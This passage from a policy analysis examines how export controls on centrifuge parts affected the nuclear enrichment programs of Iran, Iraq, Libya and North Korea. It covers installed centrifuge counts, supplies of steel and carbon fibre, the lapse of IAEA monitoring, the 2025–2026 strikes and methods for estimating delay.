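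The table's 2021 count comes from that survey. The later counts come from *Updated Highlights of Comprehensive Survey of Iran’s Advanced Centrifuges for December 2022* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2022), the Institute for Science and International Security (2024), Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2024), their 2025 report of the same title, and a June 2025 table by Iran Watch.

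| Date | Advanced centrifuges installed | Added since the previous row | Estimated output per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | Very few, for testing | – | Very small |
| November 2020 | Roughly 500 to 600 | Roughly 500 to 600 | About 2,000 SWU |
| November 2021 | 2,101 | About 1,600 | About 8,400 SWU |
| November 2022 | 4,515 | About 2,400 | About 18,000 SWU |
| February 2024 | Nearly 7,400 | About 2,900 | About 30,000 SWU |
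| May 2024 | Nearly 7,400 | None | About 30,000 SWU |
| October 2024 | Nearly 11,700 | About 4,300 | About 46,000 SWU |
| February 2025 | 13,355 | About 1,700 | About 52,000 SWU |
| May 2025 | About 14,600 | About 1,300 | About 57,000 SWU |

The 2020 figures are approximate because Albright and colleagues give only growth rates for the earlier years. Where the sources give no output, the table uses about four SWU per machine, the average in their totals. The last row instead uses the Institute's estimate for each model.

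In 2013 Iran added about 1,000 advanced centrifuges. It added more than twice as many in the year to November 2022, and about 7,200 in the year to May 2025. In that last year it gained about 27,000 SWU of output, more than the combined output of all the centrifuges it had in place in November 2022, including IR-1s.

The number of centrifuges Iran installed is a poor guide to how fast it was making them in any given month. It installed none between February and May 2024 and then, after the IAEA's board censured it in June, added about 4,300 in five and a half months. Iran more likely took many of these machines out of storage than made them all in that time.

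Iran was also installing machines faster than it put them to use. In late October 2024, only 15 of its 37 IR-2m cascades at Natanz were enriching uranium. In May 2025, nearly 4,000 of its IR-2ms, IR-4s and IR-6s stood idle. Some may have been waiting for final checks, and Iran may have wanted others as a reserve or a bargaining chip, but if it had been short of rotors, it probably would not have had so many idle machines.

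Sabotage is the best-documented cause of delay in these years. In 2020 it wrecked a centre at Natanz that Iran had built to assemble up to several thousand advanced centrifuges a year. In April 2021 another attack affected half the IR-1 and IR-2m cascades in the main plant, and in June a third hit a factory at Karaj, near Tehran, that made centrifuge parts. After these attacks, the Institute thought Iran could make only several hundred advanced machines a year. It cites a Wall Street Journal report that Karaj resumed limited production in August and had made parts for at least 170 centrifuges by mid-November. Iran installed more machines in the following year than in the year of the attacks, so the sabotage either did less lasting damage than the Institute thought or left a large store of finished machines untouched.

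### Where the steel and carbon fibre came from

In 2021 steel still looked like a problem for Iran. The Institute thought that difficulty buying tightly controlled materials abroad might be limiting production of the IR-2m, which has a maraging steel bellows. Burkhard and Albright write in *Further Indications of Iran’s Renewed Interest in Maraging Steel* that Iran had not made any IR-2ms in years, which led to speculation that steel was the bottleneck.

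There were also signs that Iran was returning to steel. It had declared that the IR-6 had carbon-fibre bellows, but in January 2021 the IAEA verified that Iran had made metal ones. Burkhard and Albright consider maraging steel the most logical choice of metal. Carbon-fibre bellows are much harder to make, and the Institute believed that Iran was still struggling with them, so Iran had good reason to change back once it could get the steel. As weaker evidence, Burkhard and Albright note that two Iranian researchers had translated a Western textbook on maraging steel, though the book does not appear to cover how to produce it.

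Iran installed 1,566 more IR-2ms in the autumn of 2022. Albright and colleagues could not tell whether Iran had made them since 2018 or before 2016. They had long suspected that Iran built 3,000 IR-2ms before the 2015 deal took effect, installed about 1,000 and hid the rest. If so, the new machines would not be evidence of Iran's steel supply in 2022.

Old stock cannot fully explain the later numbers. Iran had about 6,400 IR-2ms in its main plant by October 2024 and about 7,060 at all its plants by May 2025. Even if 3,000 dated from before the deal, Iran must have made at least 4,000 since, plus any replacements for machines lost to sabotage. The steel shortage therefore probably ended between 2021 and 2024. This assumes that the newer IR-2ms still have steel bellows. Iran Watch listed them that way in June 2025, but it took the information on materials from its own 2021 report, and Iran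 could have changed the design since.

Carbon fibre seems to have stopped limiting Iran earlier. By February 2021 Iran had installed, or was installing, about 300 IR-4s and 300 IR-6s, and it went on to install thousands of each. The IR-2ms and IR-4s it had in May 2025 together contained nearly 23,000 carbon-fibre rotor tubes. Iran may have solved its supply problem well before 2021. Because of its agreements with the six powers, it installed hardly any advanced centrifuges between late 2013 and 2019, but it could have been buying fibre, or learning to make it, throughout those years. Export controls therefore did not cause most of the delay between the empty positions of 2013 and the full cascades of the 2020s.

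It is unclear where Iran got the carbon fibre. In 2019 it was making rotor tubes from fibre that inspectors did not have under continuous surveillance, according to a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank (FDD, 2019). The Institute wrote in 2021 that Iran had been more successful at evading controls on materials for the IR-4 and IR-6 than for the IR-2m, which implies that it was importing the fibre. But Iran also has two fibre plants of its own. Their fibre looked too low in quality for centrifuges in 2015, but it may have improved since.

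The source of the steel is just as uncertain. Voûte and Lincy reported Iranian production lines in 2021, but these may not have made steel good enough for bellows. Burkhard and Albright call it "a public mystery" whether Iran could make the high-grade steel or had found a foreign supplier willing to defy the sanctions.

Any verdict on the controls depends partly on whether Iran made or imported its steel and fibre. If it learned to make both, the controls were useful only for a limited time, and stricter enforcement now would achieve little. If it was importing them, it still depended on foreign suppliers in 2025, so the controls would have failed because of smuggling, and better enforcement could cause another shortage. Both may be true to some extent, since Iran could have used its own steel with foreign fibre.

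The Institute found that Iran's newer centrifuges produced more mainly because they were longer, and that Iran had trouble running them at the higher speeds that carbon fibre allows. Inferior fibre, whether made in Iran or bought on the black market, could explain this, but so could poor design or assembly.

### Losing count of rotors and bellows

The IAEA's inventory of bellows would have been the best evidence of when the steel shortage ended, but the monitoring that was to last 20 years under the 2015 deal lasted only about five.

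In February 2021 Iran stopped letting inspectors see recordings from the cameras in its centrifuge workshops. The cameras kept running until June 2022, when Iran had the IAEA remove all 27 installed under the deal. In May 2023, according to Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, the agency put cameras back in workshops at Isfahan that made rotor tubes and bellows (IAEA 2023), but inspectors could not obtain the recordings. Later that year the IAEA wrote that even if Iran resumed full cooperation, the agency would have to establish a new baseline for centrifuges, rotors and bellows, because it could not reconstruct what had happened in the meantime.

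Inspectors kept visiting the declared plants until June 2025, so outsiders could still count the centrifuges there. Iran Watch calculates from those counts that Iran probably made at least 13,345 IR-2ms, IR-4s and IR-6s between February 2021 and May 2025, an average of about 260 a month. The true number may be lower, because some of the machines counted may have been made earlier. If Iran did hide 2,000 IR-2ms before 2016, and also reinstalled several hundred that it had openly stored under the deal, the minimum falls to about 11,000.

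The calculation also leaves out centrifuges that broke and those that Iran kept elsewhere. Iran Watch estimates that if Iran made 10 percent more centrifuges than it installed, it would have over 1,300 spares. The 10 percent is an illustration, and nobody has published evidence for that figure or any other. The real number of spares could be close to zero or several thousand.

Forecasts made without the missing data have been fairly accurate. In late 2022 Albright and colleagues expected Iran to reach about 9,400 advanced centrifuges in no less than a year or two. Iran had nearly 7,400 after 15 months and nearly 11,700 after 23 months. This forecast could be checked because inspectors could visit the plants where the centrifuges were installed. Estimates of how much steel and fibre Iran used, or how many rotors it had left over, have not been tested in a comparable way.

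### The strikes of 2025 and 2026

On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States later joined the attacks, which lasted 12 days. Iran's three enrichment plants held nearly 22,000 centrifuges at the time, including about 7,300 IR-1s, by Iran Watch's count. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) assesses from satellite images that the underground halls at Natanz suffered extensive damage and that Fordow probably suffered very significant damage.

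The strikes also hit the factories. According to the IAEA, they destroyed two buildings at Karaj and hit a workshop at Isfahan and a building in Tehran where Iran had made and tested advanced rotors. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with inspectors. That autumn the UN sanctions of 2006 to 2010 came back into force through the "snapback" provision of the 2015 deal. In November Iran declared that an agreement it had reached with the agency in Cairo was no longer valid (IAEA 2026).

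A second campaign lasted from February to April 2026. It struck Karaj again, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026). The IAEA stopped its verification work in Iran after 28 February, and in June it could not report the condition of Iran's centrifuges or related equipment.

Stricker and Dubowitz write in *Iran's Nuclear Enrichment Progress* that, for the first time since 2006, Iran is not enriching uranium and has no operating enrichment plants. That is probably true of the three plants that inspectors knew well, but nobody can check the rest. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the first strikes, and inspectors have never seen it. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report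 of 13 November 2026, in which the agency said it still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material.

Satellite images show some rebuilding. The Institute for Science and International Security's *New Activity at the Esfahan Nuclear Site* (2026) describes a new roof over a bombed building at Isfahan that may have been used to make centrifuges. The roof could cover repairs or hide the salvage of whatever survived. After the second campaign, The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war* reported that CNN had found repairs at Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz, but none at the Natanz, Fordow or Isfahan sites. The Institute's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* notes that Iran announced in 2020 that it would assemble several thousand advanced centrifuges a year inside the mountain. The complex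 was not yet operating at the time of that assessment, a few months after the June 2025 strikes.

Most published assessments estimate how fast Iran could enrich uranium for weapons and contain little about how soon it could make centrifuges again. After the June 2025 strikes, Iran Watch put the theoretical minimum time for enrichment at less than a month if most of the uranium and some centrifuges were recoverable, and at several years if almost nothing was. Neither figure includes the time to build a plant and install the machines.

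The nearest precedent is Karaj in 2021, which was producing again within about two months. Recovery would probably take longer now, because the strikes of 2025 and 2026 hit several workshops as well as the enrichment plants, and Israel killed senior nuclear scientists. A small workshop could still restart within months if its tools, materials and staff survived. Returning to the pace of 2024 would probably take years, although nobody outside Iran knows how much of that year's growth came from new production.

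### What controls can do after the strikes

Controls on parts and tools should hinder Iran more now than in 2024 if it wants to rebuild a large enrichment program. Before the strikes it had its workshops, so an embargo on machine tools could only limit their growth. It may now have to replace rotor-winding machines, precision tools and stocks of material at once. Its purchases could also give governments some warning of what it is building. They need that warning more than before because inspectors have no access.

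*Preventing Iran's Military Reconstitution*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, examines what Iran must buy after the 2026 war. It excludes the nuclear program because the damage is too hard to assess, but its findings on machine tools are also relevant to centrifuge workshops. CSIS expects Iran to buy most of its tools from China, whose products are largely adequate for making conventional weapons. Centrifuge parts may need more precise machining than drones do, so Chinese tools might not be good enough for all of them.

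CSIS identifies the electronic controllers in computer-controlled machine tools as one possible chokepoint. Siemens of Germany and Fanuc of Japan make the controllers for roughly 70 to 85 percent of the world's machines of this kind, including many Chinese ones. German and Japanese rules generally stop applying after the first export, so a controller can legally go to China and then reach Iran inside a Chinese machine. CSIS suggests that the European Union require exporters to forbid resale to Iran in their contracts, as it already does for certain sensitive goods that might reach Russia. This might raise Iran's costs, but it would depend on Chinese buyers honouring the contracts.

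A small secret plant would be much harder to delay. Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the first strikes began. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports experts' warnings that Iran may still hold enough for up to ten bombs after further enrichment. Most of the separative work on that uranium is already done. Iran Watch calculates that about 1,000 advanced centrifuges could turn 60 percent uranium into fuel for five weapons in about six weeks, but would need more than four years if they started from natural uranium.

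Iran may not need any new parts for a plant of that size. Iran Watch points out that the nearly 4,000 advanced centrifuges idle in May 2025 were less vulnerable than spinning ones to vibration and sudden power cuts, so some may be salvageable. Iran could also have spare machines that inspectors never counted. In either case an embargo would come too late to delay the plant, although Iran would still have to install the centrifuges and get them running undetected.

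## Iraq, Libya and North Korea

Unlike Pakistan and Iran, Iraq and Libya never built a working centrifuge enrichment plant, although both had foreign help and Libya tried for about twenty years. North Korea built one, apparently with less help than Libya had and in greater isolation. The three states differed greatly in what they could do for themselves, so comparing them helps to separate the effect of controls from that of a state's own weaknesses.

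### Iraq, 1987 to 1991

Iraq turned to secret uranium enrichment after Israel bombed its French-built reactor in 1981. Its planners thought centrifuges were too difficult and mainly pursued an electromagnetic method that the United States had used during the Second World War. Albright (1997), in *Iraq’s Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, dates the centrifuge program to August 1987, when scientists who had fallen out with the head of the electromagnetic program moved to their own site near Baghdad. Albright took part in the inspections after the Gulf War. The later pages of his account are on exportcontrols.info.

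Iraq's centrifuge group began with an older, less efficient type of centrifuge described in published American work. It never used this machine to enrich uranium, and Iraqi workshops had to reject many of the parts they made. In the spring of 1988 the group approached a German firm that was already helping Iraq with missiles, and the firm found German centrifuge specialists for the group. One of them brought secret drawings to Baghdad in August. Over the next two years the specialists supplied technical reports, sample parts and about 40 finished carbon-fibre rotors. Iraq concentrated on a short machine without bellows.

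Iraq had a test centrifuge spinning by about April 1990. It had a German-made rotor, and a German helped assemble it, but Iraq's own workshops made the motor and the lower bearing. In July Iraq fed uranium gas into a centrifuge, and in one run at the end of the year it got more than twice the output that Iran later got from its IR-1 centrifuge.

This was rapid progress for Iraq but not by international standards. The first test with uranium came 23 months after the first German drawings and 35 months after the program began. The unaided programs in Kemp's survey took 25 months on average to reach a design ready for mass production, and Iraq still had only prototypes. German help probably brought a weak program up to roughly the usual speed. In his chapter for Sokolski, Kemp names only Iraq and South Africa as states that received foreign help good enough, and early enough, to give them a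 useful centrifuge capability sooner.

Export controls began to hamper Iraq late in its centrifuge program. In 1988 Iraq decided to order parts for 50 test machines from European firms. Tighter controls kept it from getting every part, but Albright says it got enough for its research. West German suspicions then led a company to cancel training courses planned for 1990. Trouble over a German export licence also delayed a machine for making carbon-fibre rotors by months.

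The UN embargo that followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 hurt the centrifuge program more than any other trade control. According to Albright, Iraq was about to complete its set of machine tools for a centrifuge factory, and only the embargo kept the rest from arriving. The IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996) records that the rotor-making machine got as far as Jordan, where investigators located it in November 1995. Iraq already had enough special metals and components for thousands of centrifuges, so in 1990 it was short of the tools to make parts rather than of steel or fibre. Allied bombing stopped the program in January 1991, after only five months of the embargo, which was too short a time to show how long Iraq would have needed to get round it.

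Estimates of how far Iraq was from a working plant vary by several years. The first row below comes from a 1991 inspection report published by the United Nations, and the others come from Albright.

| Basis of the estimate | Centrifuges in place | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Plan that Iraq gave inspectors in 1991 | A cascade of 100, then one of 500 | 1993, then 1996 |
| Iraq's later declaration | 1,000, making 10 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year | 1994 |
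| Head of the centrifuge program, speaking to Albright | The same 1,000 | Not before 1997 or 1998 |
| Albright's highest estimate | 625 to 1,250, rising to between 5,125 and 10,250 | 1994, then 2000 |

Albright's estimate assumes that Iraq could buy all the materials it needed and would reject half to three-quarters of the centrifuges it made. He doubts the program head's later date because the Iraqis produced no documents to support it and had been receiving a lot of equipment and advice just before the war. If the program head was sincere, Iraq's own limitations would have put it three or four years behind the official plan, even without an embargo.

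Some well-known estimates were much shorter, but they concern methods other than centrifuges. In *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, Davis and Kay estimated that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb, based on its electromagnetic plant.

After the war Iraq hid 17 tonnes of maraging steel and enough carbon fibre for more than 1,000 centrifuges, and surrendered them only in 1995. It had designs, materials and trained people, but inspectors thought in 1998 that it could not make centrifuges in significant numbers. The inspections and the loss of its factories probably limited Iraq as much as the continuing embargo did.

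### Libya, from the early 1980s to 2003

Libya bought far more than Iraq and achieved less. The fullest account is the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), which relies heavily on what Libya told inspectors after it gave up the program. From the early 1980s until 1992, a foreign expert worked with Libyan technicians to develop a centrifuge, but they never got one to work. Khan offered to sell Libya the technology in January 1984. A senior official thought it required more scientific and industrial capacity than Libya had, and Libya declined. A few years later, Libya bought information on the P-1 from him and decided it had overpaid.

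In 1995 Libya went back to Khan's network, and in 1997 it received 20 assembled P-1s and parts for 200 more. It did not successfully test a single machine until 2000. It then began building three small cascades, the largest with 64 machines, but had finished none of them by April 2002, when it moved the equipment for security reasons. Libya says it never put uranium into any of these centrifuges.

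Libya took about three years to run one centrifuge that had arrived already assembled, a delay that a refusal to sell parts can't explain. The machines may have been bad, as many of Iran's parts were, but Libya had similar trouble with other purchases. In 1986 it bought a uranium-processing plant from a Japanese company, assembled part of it and never operated it. The Washington Institute reports that a lack of nuclear expertise "severely hampered" the country's main nuclear research centre. The government also repeatedly changed which bodies were in charge of the program between 1986 and 2003.

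Khan's network then agreed to supply almost everything. Libya ordered 5,000 P-2s after September 2000 and later raised the order to 10,000, along with the equipment to run them. According to the IAEA, firms or other bodies in 13 countries supplied the parts and equipment. Large deliveries began in December 2002, but they included no rotating parts. Albright and Hinderstein report that a South African company tried to make the maraging steel rotors and failed. Libya had bought its own precision workshop, but its technicians seem unlikely to have succeeded where experienced engineers had failed.

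The rotors, the part of a centrifuge that spins, are the clearest chokepoint in any of these three programs. With Libya's money and suppliers in 13 countries, the network could get many of the other parts, but a year after the large deliveries began it had still not delivered the rotors. It might eventually have found another maker. Albright and Hinderstein think that Libya could have assembled the plant in about four or five years if nobody had exposed the network, and that the plant could have produced enough uranium for roughly ten weapons a year. They note that the network promised technical help with any problems. Given how long Libya took over one machine, their estimate looks optimistic unless foreigners had done most of the work.

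Libya ended its program for political reasons. In October 2003 Western governments seized a ship, the BBC China, carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and in December Libya renounced nuclear weapons. Kemp writes that relief from sanctions, a little help with peaceful nuclear work and better relations with the West were enough to persuade it.

### North Korea

North Korea's program is the hardest of the three to reconstruct, because inspectors have never examined it. Braun and Chyba (2004) write in *Proliferation Rings* that North Korea was doing low-level enrichment research when it agreed with the United States in 1994 to freeze its plutonium program, and that it then decided to speed up this research. It had missiles to trade and Pakistan was short of hard currency, so in about 1998 Khan's laboratory reportedly began sending North Korea drawings and centrifuge components. Albright and Hinderstein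 find strong evidence that North Korea received at least designs, a few sample machines and lists of possible suppliers.

Outsiders argued for years about whether North Korea had a real enrichment program. The United States said in October 2002 that North Korea had admitted to one, but North Korea denied it, and in June 2004 a senior Chinese official still called the American evidence unconvincing. Analysts knew that North Koreans had visited Pakistan and that the country had bought several materials used in centrifuges but, according to Kemp, they could not confirm that its interest went beyond curiosity.

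In November 2010 North Korea showed a modern centrifuge hall at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site, to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and two colleagues from Stanford University. Their hosts said that the hall contained 2,000 centrifuges with a total output of 8,000 SWU a year. That is 4 SWU a year per machine, close to the estimates for Iran's IR-2m. The hosts also said that North Korea had made the machines itself and that the rotors were made of an alloy containing iron, which suggests maraging steel. The visitors could not inspect the machines closely or see where the parts were made.

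The hosts also said construction had begun only in April 2009. Few engineers could build and install 2,000 centrifuges in 19 months without practising elsewhere first, so North Korea probably had an earlier plant or workshop that it did not show. In 2014 Kemp thought there were strong reasons to suspect other sites at unknown locations.

Since September 2024 North Korean state media have published photographs of Kim Jong Un touring halls full of centrifuges, and have mentioned a new model. The IAEA thought the first photographs were consistent with a suspected enrichment plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang. In June 2025 it reported that North Korea was putting up a similar building at Yongbyon. The photographs leave little doubt that North Korea can produce centrifuges in quantity, but they don't show whether it also makes the steel and magnets for them or still buys these abroad.

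If serious work began in about 1998, North Korea took at most twelve years to build a plant of 2,000 machines. Pakistan took about seven years to get enough material for a bomb, but North Korea could have reached the same stage well before it invited visitors to the plant. There is no good date from which to measure any delay caused by the controls.

### Weak programs or missing parts

Kemp and Hymans blame failures like Libya's chiefly on how states run their programs. In *Achieving nuclear ambitions*, Hymans (2012) titles his chapter on Iraq "Spinning in place" and describes the country's search for a bomb as "fruitless". He finds that many weapons projects outside these three states also failed or ran late.

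Iraq's electromagnetic program is strong evidence for this view, because it went badly even though controls did little to hinder it. Iraq chose the method partly because the main equipment was on no export control list and Iraqi engineers could build the prototypes themselves. After about eight years, the program had produced only some 1.3 kg of low-enriched uranium. Albright calculates that in 1990 three of its main experimental machines did only about 15 percent of the work they would have done at full design current. The production plant was at least a year behind schedule. Inspectors found no sign that Iraq had made more than a few grams of weapon-usable material by any method, according to FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a digest of their reports.

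But Iraq's centrifuge group did better in three years, in the same country and under the same leaders, after German specialists joined it. That suggests foreign help can make up for some of what a state lacks, so cutting it off should slow a weak state more than a strong one. Defenders of controls make this argument, and Kemp accepts part of it. Albright goes further and writes that the 1990 embargo "significantly impaired" Iraq's ability to make centrifuges.

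Defenders of the controls are probably right about Iraq but only partly right about Libya. Iraq in 1990 could use machine tools that it could not make, so withholding them would have delayed it. Libya struggled to use even the complete centrifuges it had, so refusing it another few hundred parts would hardly have mattered. But a seller offering a whole plant and the experts to run it might have given Libya a capability it had no prospect of building. Closing down such a seller may stop a state that weak from enriching uranium at all.

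North Korea is hard for both sides to explain. It is poor and isolated, so controls should have hurt it badly, yet it built its plants. It is also the kind of one-man regime that Montgomery expects to manage such projects poorly. Its earlier work on plutonium may have given it engineers and managers that Libya never had. The case also shows the danger of judging a state's institutions by whether its program succeeded, which makes the explanation circular. For Libya, there is separate evidence of weak institutions, such as the uranium plant it bought and never ran.

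Braun and Chyba argued in 2004 that states such as Pakistan, North Korea, Iran and Libya would eventually make export controls on the older suppliers irrelevant by trading with one another for whatever each could not make. Later events only partly support this. Khan's network gave North Korea designs and samples, and North Korea built its own centrifuges. The network sent Libya much more, but the network's workshops had not produced the rotors, and they depended on metals, equipment and smaller parts imported from countries that did have export controls.

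### Early warning

A control that causes little delay can still be useful if it helps reveal a program through its purchases, as happened with Pakistan. Kemp cites a 2005 American commission, which found that a "disproportionately large volume" of what US intelligence knew about Libya concerned its purchases. Albright and Hinderstein write that by 2000 American intelligence had at least partly penetrated Khan's network, which led to the seizure of the BBC China. Kemp also cites IAEA officials who said that a German engineer in the network led investigators to South Africa's secret centrifuge program.

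Programs that bought little or nothing abroad, such as the Soviet and Chinese ones, stayed hidden much longer. In the 1970s an informant told the United States that China had made weapons-grade uranium with centrifuges, but analysts could not check this and kept reporting no credible evidence of a plant. The matter remained unclear for almost two decades. But both countries were very large and closed, and already had nuclear weapons, so they might have hidden their plants even if they had imported some parts.

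Purchases are also a less reliable signal than these examples suggest. By Kemp's account, Libya's program went undetected for about 16 years, and Libya was buying from Khan for part of that time. Iraq bought on an enormous scale, yet the IAEA says there was only press speculation about secret work before the war, not hard information. The first inspectors in 1991 did arrive with orders to trace a suspected centrifuge program, so Kemp's claim that other governments missed it entirely goes a little too far. Business Recorder reported that in March 2004, months after Libya had opened its program to inspectors, another shipment of centrifuge parts reached the country without the governments that had seized the BBC China noticing.

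As with Pakistan, governments were slow to act on some warnings. Sokolski complains that Washington acted "only very belatedly" on what it knew about North Korean enrichment. A Western security official quoted by Zawya (2004) said the lesson of Libya was that collecting intelligence is pointless without "executive action that follows".

Pakistan, Iraq, Iran, Libya and South Africa all began centrifuge work on their own and only later came to rely on foreign sellers, which gave other governments a chance to detect their programs. Kemp therefore argues that if tighter controls close the black market, the next state may keep making its own parts and stay hidden. Iraq had already reacted to outside pressure in a similar way. The head of its enrichment program told inspectors that the program could not have gone ahead without the Israeli attack on the reactor, which had been due to operate under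 international inspection.

How long controls on centrifuge parts delay a state depends on its engineering ability. Forcing Libya to make its own centrifuges would have nearly stopped its program, since it had already spent about a decade trying to develop one with a single foreign expert, without success. A country with good engineers might build a simple centrifuge in about two years without being noticed. Controls on parts would delay that country least, and they risk reducing the warning other states get the most.

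A government can try to preserve its warning of an enrichment program by watching the supply network instead of closing it at once, but some parts then get through. American intelligence had sources in or close to Khan's network for about three years before the seizure of the BBC China, and Libya received large numbers of P-2 components in that time. The delay in closing the network did little harm, mainly because Libya never received the rotors.

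## How estimates of delay were made

The delay that a control causes is the difference between two dates:

delay = T_observed − T_counterfactual

T_observed is the date the state reached some stage, such as its first working cascade. T_counterfactual is the date it would have reached the same stage if suppliers had sold it whatever it asked for. Historians can look up T_observed, sometimes only to within a year or two, but they have to guess T_counterfactual.

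Hymans, in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, warns that a counterfactual soon becomes implausible unless it is a "minimal rewrite" of what happened. For example, asking when Iraq would have got a bomb if the Gulf War had not stopped it means imagining a Saddam Hussein who didn't invade Kuwait. By this standard, it is reasonable to ask what Pakistan would have done with the 9,000 bellows that France stopped in 1979. It is much harder to say when Iran would have enriched uranium without any export controls, because it might have bought a complete plant and never dealt with Khan. But a government deciding whether to keep its controls needs an answer to this harder question.

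### Forecasts that slipped

An old forecast is the easiest counterfactual to find. If analysts expected a state to have a bomb in 1999 and it still had none in 2011, something seems to have delayed it by at least twelve years.

The Congressional Research Service quotes several early American forecasts for Iran. In 1985 the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the US intelligence agencies, noted Iran's interest in facilities that could eventually produce material for a nuclear weapon, and thought this "would take at least a decade". In 1986 CIA analysts thought that long-range missiles would give Iran a reason to develop nuclear weapons in the late 1990s. In 1996 an intelligence report concluded that Iran could produce a weapon by the end of the decade, "if significant foreign assistance were provided".

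Iran did not enrich uranium in a full-sized cascade until 2006, and it has built no known weapon. Yet none of these forecasts was clearly wrong. A forecast of "at least a decade" has no upper limit, and the CIA was describing a motive more than a schedule. Iran received foreign assistance in 1996, when Khan's network made its last large delivery, but many of the parts were bad, and the forecasters could fairly say they had meant better help. We can use their date as a counterfactual only if we know whether Iran got the help they had in mind.

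Israeli officials were more definite. The first four forecasts below come from *A nuclear Iran?*, a January 2011 column in the Los Angeles Times, and the last comes from Hymans.

| Date of forecast | Source | When Iran might have a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Foreign minister | 1999 |
| 2001 | Defence minister | 2005 |
| 2009 | Prime Minister Netanyahu | At the "nuclear threshold" by early 2011 |
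| January 2011 | Israeli officials | 2015 at the earliest |
| About 2013 | Israeli intelligence | 2015 or 2016 at the earliest |

The estimated delay depends on which forecast it is measured against. If the officials of January 2011 were right about 2015, Iran's program was 16 years late by the 1992 forecast, ten years late by the 2001 forecast, and about four years late by Netanyahu's.

Even the four years would not measure the effect of export controls. Hillary Clinton, then Secretary of State, credited economic sanctions. The Los Angeles Times also credited sabotage, and said that controls on centrifuge materials had probably mattered more than the broad sanctions. Nobody divided the years among these causes. The dates of 2015 and 2016 also passed, but by then Iran had agreed to limit its program.

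Another official measure is breakout time, the time a state would need to produce a weapon, or the uranium for one, once it decided to. In *Effectiveness of United States–Led Economic Sanctions as a Counterproliferation Tool*, a master's thesis, the American naval officer Millwee (2015) counts pressure on Iran as effective if it lengthened breakout time or forced hard economic choices. Enrichment increased while sanctions were in force, so he concludes that they failed to slow the program, although he thinks the wider pressure campaign brought Iran to negotiate.

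Millwee's first conclusion doesn't follow, because he compares Iran only with its own past. Sanctions slow a program if it grows less than it would have without them. Breakout time can also change for reasons unrelated to a state's ability to make parts. In October 2013 an American official told senators that Iran would need two or three months to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. According to American officials, the 2015 deal lengthened that to a year. It did so by limiting the machines and uranium Iran could use, while Iran's engineers still knew how to make centrifuges.

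### Plans and stocks of steel

A state's own plan can also serve as an estimate of how fast it would have progressed without the controls. Williamson probably used Pakistan's schedule this way to reach his estimate of a two-year delay. Published figures allow the same calculation for Iran's IR-2m centrifuge.

Iran planned 18 cascades of IR-2ms for its main plant and had installed six by August 2013, 22 months after it filled its first test cascade. With the IR-1, it had gone from one test cascade to 18 cascades in about 20 months. At that pace it would have installed six in about seven months, so by August 2013 it was about 15 months behind. If it had continued at the slower pace, all 18 would have taken 66 months, almost four years longer than with the IR-1. The interim agreement of November 2013 stopped the installation, so this projection is untested. Difficulty getting carbon fibre can't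 account for all of the 15 months, since the IR-2m was also harder to build than the IR-1.

Plans can be unrealistic, and they go out of date. In 2001 Iran began building a plant for more than 50,000 centrifuges, but it has never had even half that many. It was still far short of that number in May 2025, even though its shortage of steel had probably been over for at least a year. Its enrichment capacity, however, had passed the planned level in 2024. 50,000 IR-1s would have produced about 40,000 SWU a year, and by May 2025 Iran's advanced centrifuges alone could produce about 57,000.

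Other estimates start from a shortage of material. If a state has a known stock of steel and can get no more, then

maximum number of machines = stock ÷ amount needed per machine.

Albright used this kind of reasoning in January 2011, when he told the Los Angeles Times that Iran might be running out of maraging steel, and again in his forecast with Walrond later that year. Iran went on to install about 18,000 IR-1s, so any ceiling was higher than the shortage had suggested. Outsiders did not know how much steel Iran had hidden, or how much more it could buy or make. Iran could also change the amount of steel in each machine, as it did with the IR-2m.

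Converting a ceiling on the number of centrifuges into a delay requires a further guess about when the state would have passed that number without the controls.

Later evidence raised another doubt about such ceilings. In 2018 Israeli agents took an archive of documents on Iran's weapons program from a building in Tehran. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Atomic Archive* reports what a panel of former officials and other experts concluded the documents imply for export controls. According to Israeli briefings on the archive, Iran could make its own maraging steel, vacuum pumps and pressure transducers. Some panel members doubted that it could make them well or in quantity.

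Iran may have tried to buy these goods even if it could make them. One panelist pointed out that Iraqi engineers had preferred to import parts because the regime was less likely to punish them when a foreign part failed. Iranian engineers may have had similar reasons. If so, an outsider who treats every attempted purchase as proof of a shortage will exaggerate how much the state needs from abroad and set the ceiling too low.

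### Subtracting the average of unaided programs

Kemp's average of 25 months for programs without foreign help seems to offer a firmer baseline. The calculation is simple:

estimated delay = (date of milestone − date of start) − 25 months.

Iran bought its first centrifuge drawings in early 1987 and ran a centrifuge successfully in 1998, about eleven years (132 months) later. Subtracting 25 months leaves 107 months, or almost nine years.

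The estimated delay doubles if the milestone is production cascades. Iran had its first two cascades in the main plant by early 2007, about 240 months after it got the drawings. The same subtraction leaves a delay of 215 months, or about 18 years.

Estimates of delay depend just as much on the starting date. Iran told inspectors that it had chosen centrifuges in 1985, but it did not assign more people to the work until 1997.

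| Start | Excess over the average, to the first successful test (1998) | Excess over the average, to the first production cascades (early 2007) |
|---|---|---|
| 1985, Iran chooses centrifuges | 11 years | 20 years |
| 1987, Iran buys drawings | 9 years | 18 years |
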